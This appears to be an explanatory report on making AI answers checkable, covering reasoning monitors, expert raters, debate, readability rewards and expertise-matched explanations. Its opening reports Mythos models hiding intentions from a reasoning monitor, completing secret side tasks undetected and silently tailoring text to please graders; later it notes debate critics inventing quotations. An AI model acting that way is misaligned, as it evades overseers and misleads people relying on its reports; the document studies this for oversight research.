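Legible reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model easier to monitor. Mythos 5 wrote denser reasoning than its predecessors, but Anthropic found it generally worse than the earlier Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was more legible than Mythos 5, yet in some of Anthropic's tests it was better than any other model at completing a secret side task undetected.

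A model's text may leave out information that a checker needs. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity, it found that the model sometimes considered how to satisfy a possible grader but almost never wrote this down. These considerations affected its writing, for example by leading it to emphasize how well it was following instructions. The model did adjust its language to an evaluator, but by adding reassurance instead of technical terms.

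The amount of text is another obstacle. To review Mythos 5's training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, had older Claude models summarize them and flag anything surprising, and had researchers review the summaries. A summary can put jargon into plain language, but the reader then has to trust that the summarizer understood what the jargon meant and left out nothing important.

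### Hiring experts

One remedy is to employ raters who know the subject. The reward model for InstructGPT used 33,207 prompts. If an expert spent ten minutes on each, the time Wen and colleagues allowed for judging a program, the work would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years for one full-time person. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, it would cost about $550,000, compared with $110,000 at $20 an hour. A large AI company can afford either, so the harder part is probably finding specialists in every subject users ask about.

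Expertise is also narrower than a job title or degree suggests. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) recruited 40 students with backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business. Each student used a chatbot to investigate one task in each field and rated their own expertise on every question they asked. They called themselves proficient or expert on only 13% of the 1,270 questions, although one task in three was in their own field. Senior specialists would presumably rate themselves higher, but even a cardiologist may know little about a particular drug trial.

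Even evaluators who know the subject can check badly. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators knew Python, but they accepted nearly half of the model's wrong programs after it was trained. Experts may also fail to notice that an answer is too technical for its user, because they understand the terms. A developer that relied only on expert raters might therefore get more accurate answers that lay users still can't follow.

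### Debate

Debate is a way to help a judge who isn't an expert. One model defends an answer, another criticizes it, and the judge decides between them. The judge only has to recognize a mistake once the critic has pointed it out, not find it unaided.

Suppose a model writes that a company's profits fell because of "adverse margin dynamics". A lay judge might mistake this for a cause. A critic could point out that the phrase only restates the fall in profits, and ask whether wages, prices or something else changed. The judge can follow that objection without having studied finance.

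The experiments by Kenton and colleagues support part of this idea. Debate helped even a weak judge, although the critic sometimes invented quotations. A critic can also use jargon, perhaps to make a sound answer look naive. The judges were models marking mathematics, so the results don't show whether an untrained person could follow the critic's objections in medicine or law.

### Rewarding plain language

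Developers could instead train models to write plainly. Bharadwaj and colleagues taught reward models to reject jargon, but a developer can also use a readability score as the reward. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, the test of health answers also spelled RephQA, tried this with three small models. The reward was:

```
reward = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × medical terms + γ × trivial)
```

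Here "grade" is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and "medical terms" is the percentage of words that appear in a medical dictionary. "Trivial" is 1 if an answer has no content and 0 otherwise. α, β and γ set the weight of each penalty. An answer earns the highest reward if it reads at a sixth-grade level and contains no medical terms. The strongest version of the method directed more of the penalty at the medical terms themselves during training.

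Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy by giving each answer to another model, which had to use it to answer a multiple-choice question. This tests whether the answer contains the necessary information, not whether a patient would understand it. The table combines their results for all 533 questions and compares training with asking for plain language.

| Model and method | Grade level | Medical terms | Accuracy |
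|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked | 6.0 | 3.5% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 5.8 | 1.9% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, asked | 4.4 | 3.1% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained | 5.4 | 1.0% | 80% |

Training led both Llama and Qwen to use fewer medical terms, but it made Llama less accurate and Qwen more accurate. A third model, BioMistral, was also less accurate after training than when it was only asked to write plainly.

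Qwen's accuracy was 85% when it wrote at its usual ninth-grade level. Asking for plain language lowered its writing to about a fourth-grade level, well below the target, and lowered its accuracy by 10 points. Training brought the writing closer to sixth grade and recovered about half of the lost accuracy, even though it removed most of the remaining medical terms. So extreme simplification seems to have hurt Qwen's accuracy more than the loss of jargon did.

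An obvious weakness of the method is that its reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. The 36,060 training questions had no reference answers to compare with. A model trained only for readability can meet its target by leaving things out. Rewarding readability only when an answer is also correct and complete might avoid this, as in prover-verifier training, but someone would have to supply the correct answers.

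### Matching the reader

One fixed reading level can't suit both a patient and a doctor. An assistant could try to work out what each person knows, but their question may not give enough evidence. A novice can copy a technical question from a website, and an expert can ask a simple one to save time.

In *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026), GPT-4o judged the expertise behind each question five times. Agreement between the five judgments was 41 on one set of questions and 31 on another, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o also replied "unknown" for 28% of the first set and 83% of the second. The questions came from exams and had no real user behind them, so "unknown" was arguably the right answer. The inconsistency is more worrying, because the same person could get a beginner's explanation one day and a specialist's the next.

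Cao and Huang built a system that asks about the user's knowledge before it answers. They trained it to choose its questions using simulated users who each lacked some of the relevant knowledge. With only 1.2 questions on average, the system made estimates of expertise nearly three times as accurate. But real people may find even one quiz question annoying, and they may overstate what they know.

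Park and colleagues tried to estimate people's expertise from how they type, without asking them extra questions. Experts typed specialist terms faster and more steadily than beginners did. The system received the question, typing data and ten earlier questions with that person's ratings of their own expertise. On a five-point scale, its estimates were off by 0.40 points on average, compared with 1.16 for the best rival method.

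That comparison makes the improvement look larger than it is. Just over half of the questions came from self-described novices, so always guessing "novice" would give an average error of about 0.95, better than the best rival. Typing data added little, since the system's error was 0.49 with the text alone. Most of its success seems to come from the wording of the question and the examples from the same person, which a new user wouldn't have provided.

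Students in the study rated the adjusted answers 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for standard ones. The chatbot adjusted its answers using the students' own ratings of their expertise, rather than guessing it from their typing. The scores therefore show that people like answers that match what they say they know, but they don't show that automatic guessing works as well.

It is less clear whether matching also improves people's decisions. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 13 users of a business software platform took two short exams on the platform, with ten minutes and an AI assistant for each. One version of the assistant matched its answers to the user's level, giving novices fuller explanations with less jargon and experts shorter, more technical ones. The table gives the average score on questions where people used the assistant.

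| Group | People | Standard assistant | Matched assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediate | 4 | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Expert | 4 | 68.3% | 74.2% |

These differences are tiny in practice. Each exam had eight questions, so the novices' gain amounts to fewer than three extra correct answers across the whole group. People using the matched assistant said it gave them the answer directly 23% of the time, down from 47%, and said they worked the answer out from its reply 35% of the time, up from 18%. They also guessed more often. Li and colleagues suggest that matching might encourage deeper thought, but people with a few minutes left may just want the answer.

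In the study's separate set of 1,198 questions to the assistant, experts used almost twice as many of the platform's technical terms as intermediate users, yet their questions scored as easier to read. A system that inferred expertise from difficult prose would have ranked the intermediate users above the experts.

Matching explanations to the user can also put accuracy at risk. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that some models answered less accurately when a biography described the user as less educated. When a user seems to be a novice, a model should change the explanation but keep the facts the same, and developers would need to test for that separately.

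### Letting readers choose

Li and colleagues recommend combining automatic matching with controls that let people adjust an answer, although their study didn't test such controls. This would help people whose needs change, such as a patient who wants a short, plain answer at first and the full version before seeing a doctor.

An evaluator could also read both the technical and plain versions of an answer. If the technical version has an exception that the plain one lacks, the difference would be a warning. If a long technical passage shrinks to a sentence that only repeats the question, the passage may have explained nothing. But an error in the model's knowledge would probably appear in both versions, so agreement between them doesn't independently confirm the answer.

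Choice also puts the burden on readers, who may not realize that they need a different version.

### Pleasant to read or possible to check?

The main objection to these remedies is that plain wording can mislead too. A simplified answer may drop a condition, as when "this may help some patients" becomes "this helps". It can also leave out alternatives. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, an answer about cholesterol drugs named statins but merged several other drug classes into one vague sentence. A patient who can't take statins would lose the most useful part of the answer and couldn't tell from the plain version that it was missing.

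There is less evidence that plain answers sound surer than technical ones, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers tended to find that technical answers sounded surer. But the crowdworkers may have missed more factual errors in simple answers, so readers may understand every word of an answer and still miss a mistake.

An answer can therefore be pleasant to read without being easy to check. Consider two replies to the earlier question about taking potassium with blood pressure tablets:

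- Potassium isn't a good idea with your tablets.
- If your tablets are ACE inhibitors, extra potassium can build up to a dangerous level. The names of these drugs usually end in "-pril".

The first reply is easier to read, but the patient can only choose whether to believe it. The second includes a technical term and a condition, so the patient can check the name on the packet or ask a pharmacist about it. Removing "ACE inhibitors" would make the reply easier to read, but it would also take away the words the patient needs to look up the claim. A technical term with a short explanation is often better for checking than unexplained jargon or no term at all.

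Researchers need to measure whether people can check an answer separately from whether they like it. Park and colleagues' satisfaction ratings mostly measure whether people liked an answer, and a reading-level score is an even weaker measure of whether they could check it. Researchers could test checking directly by putting known errors into plain and technical versions of the same answers, then recording how many errors readers with different levels of knowledge find and how long they take.
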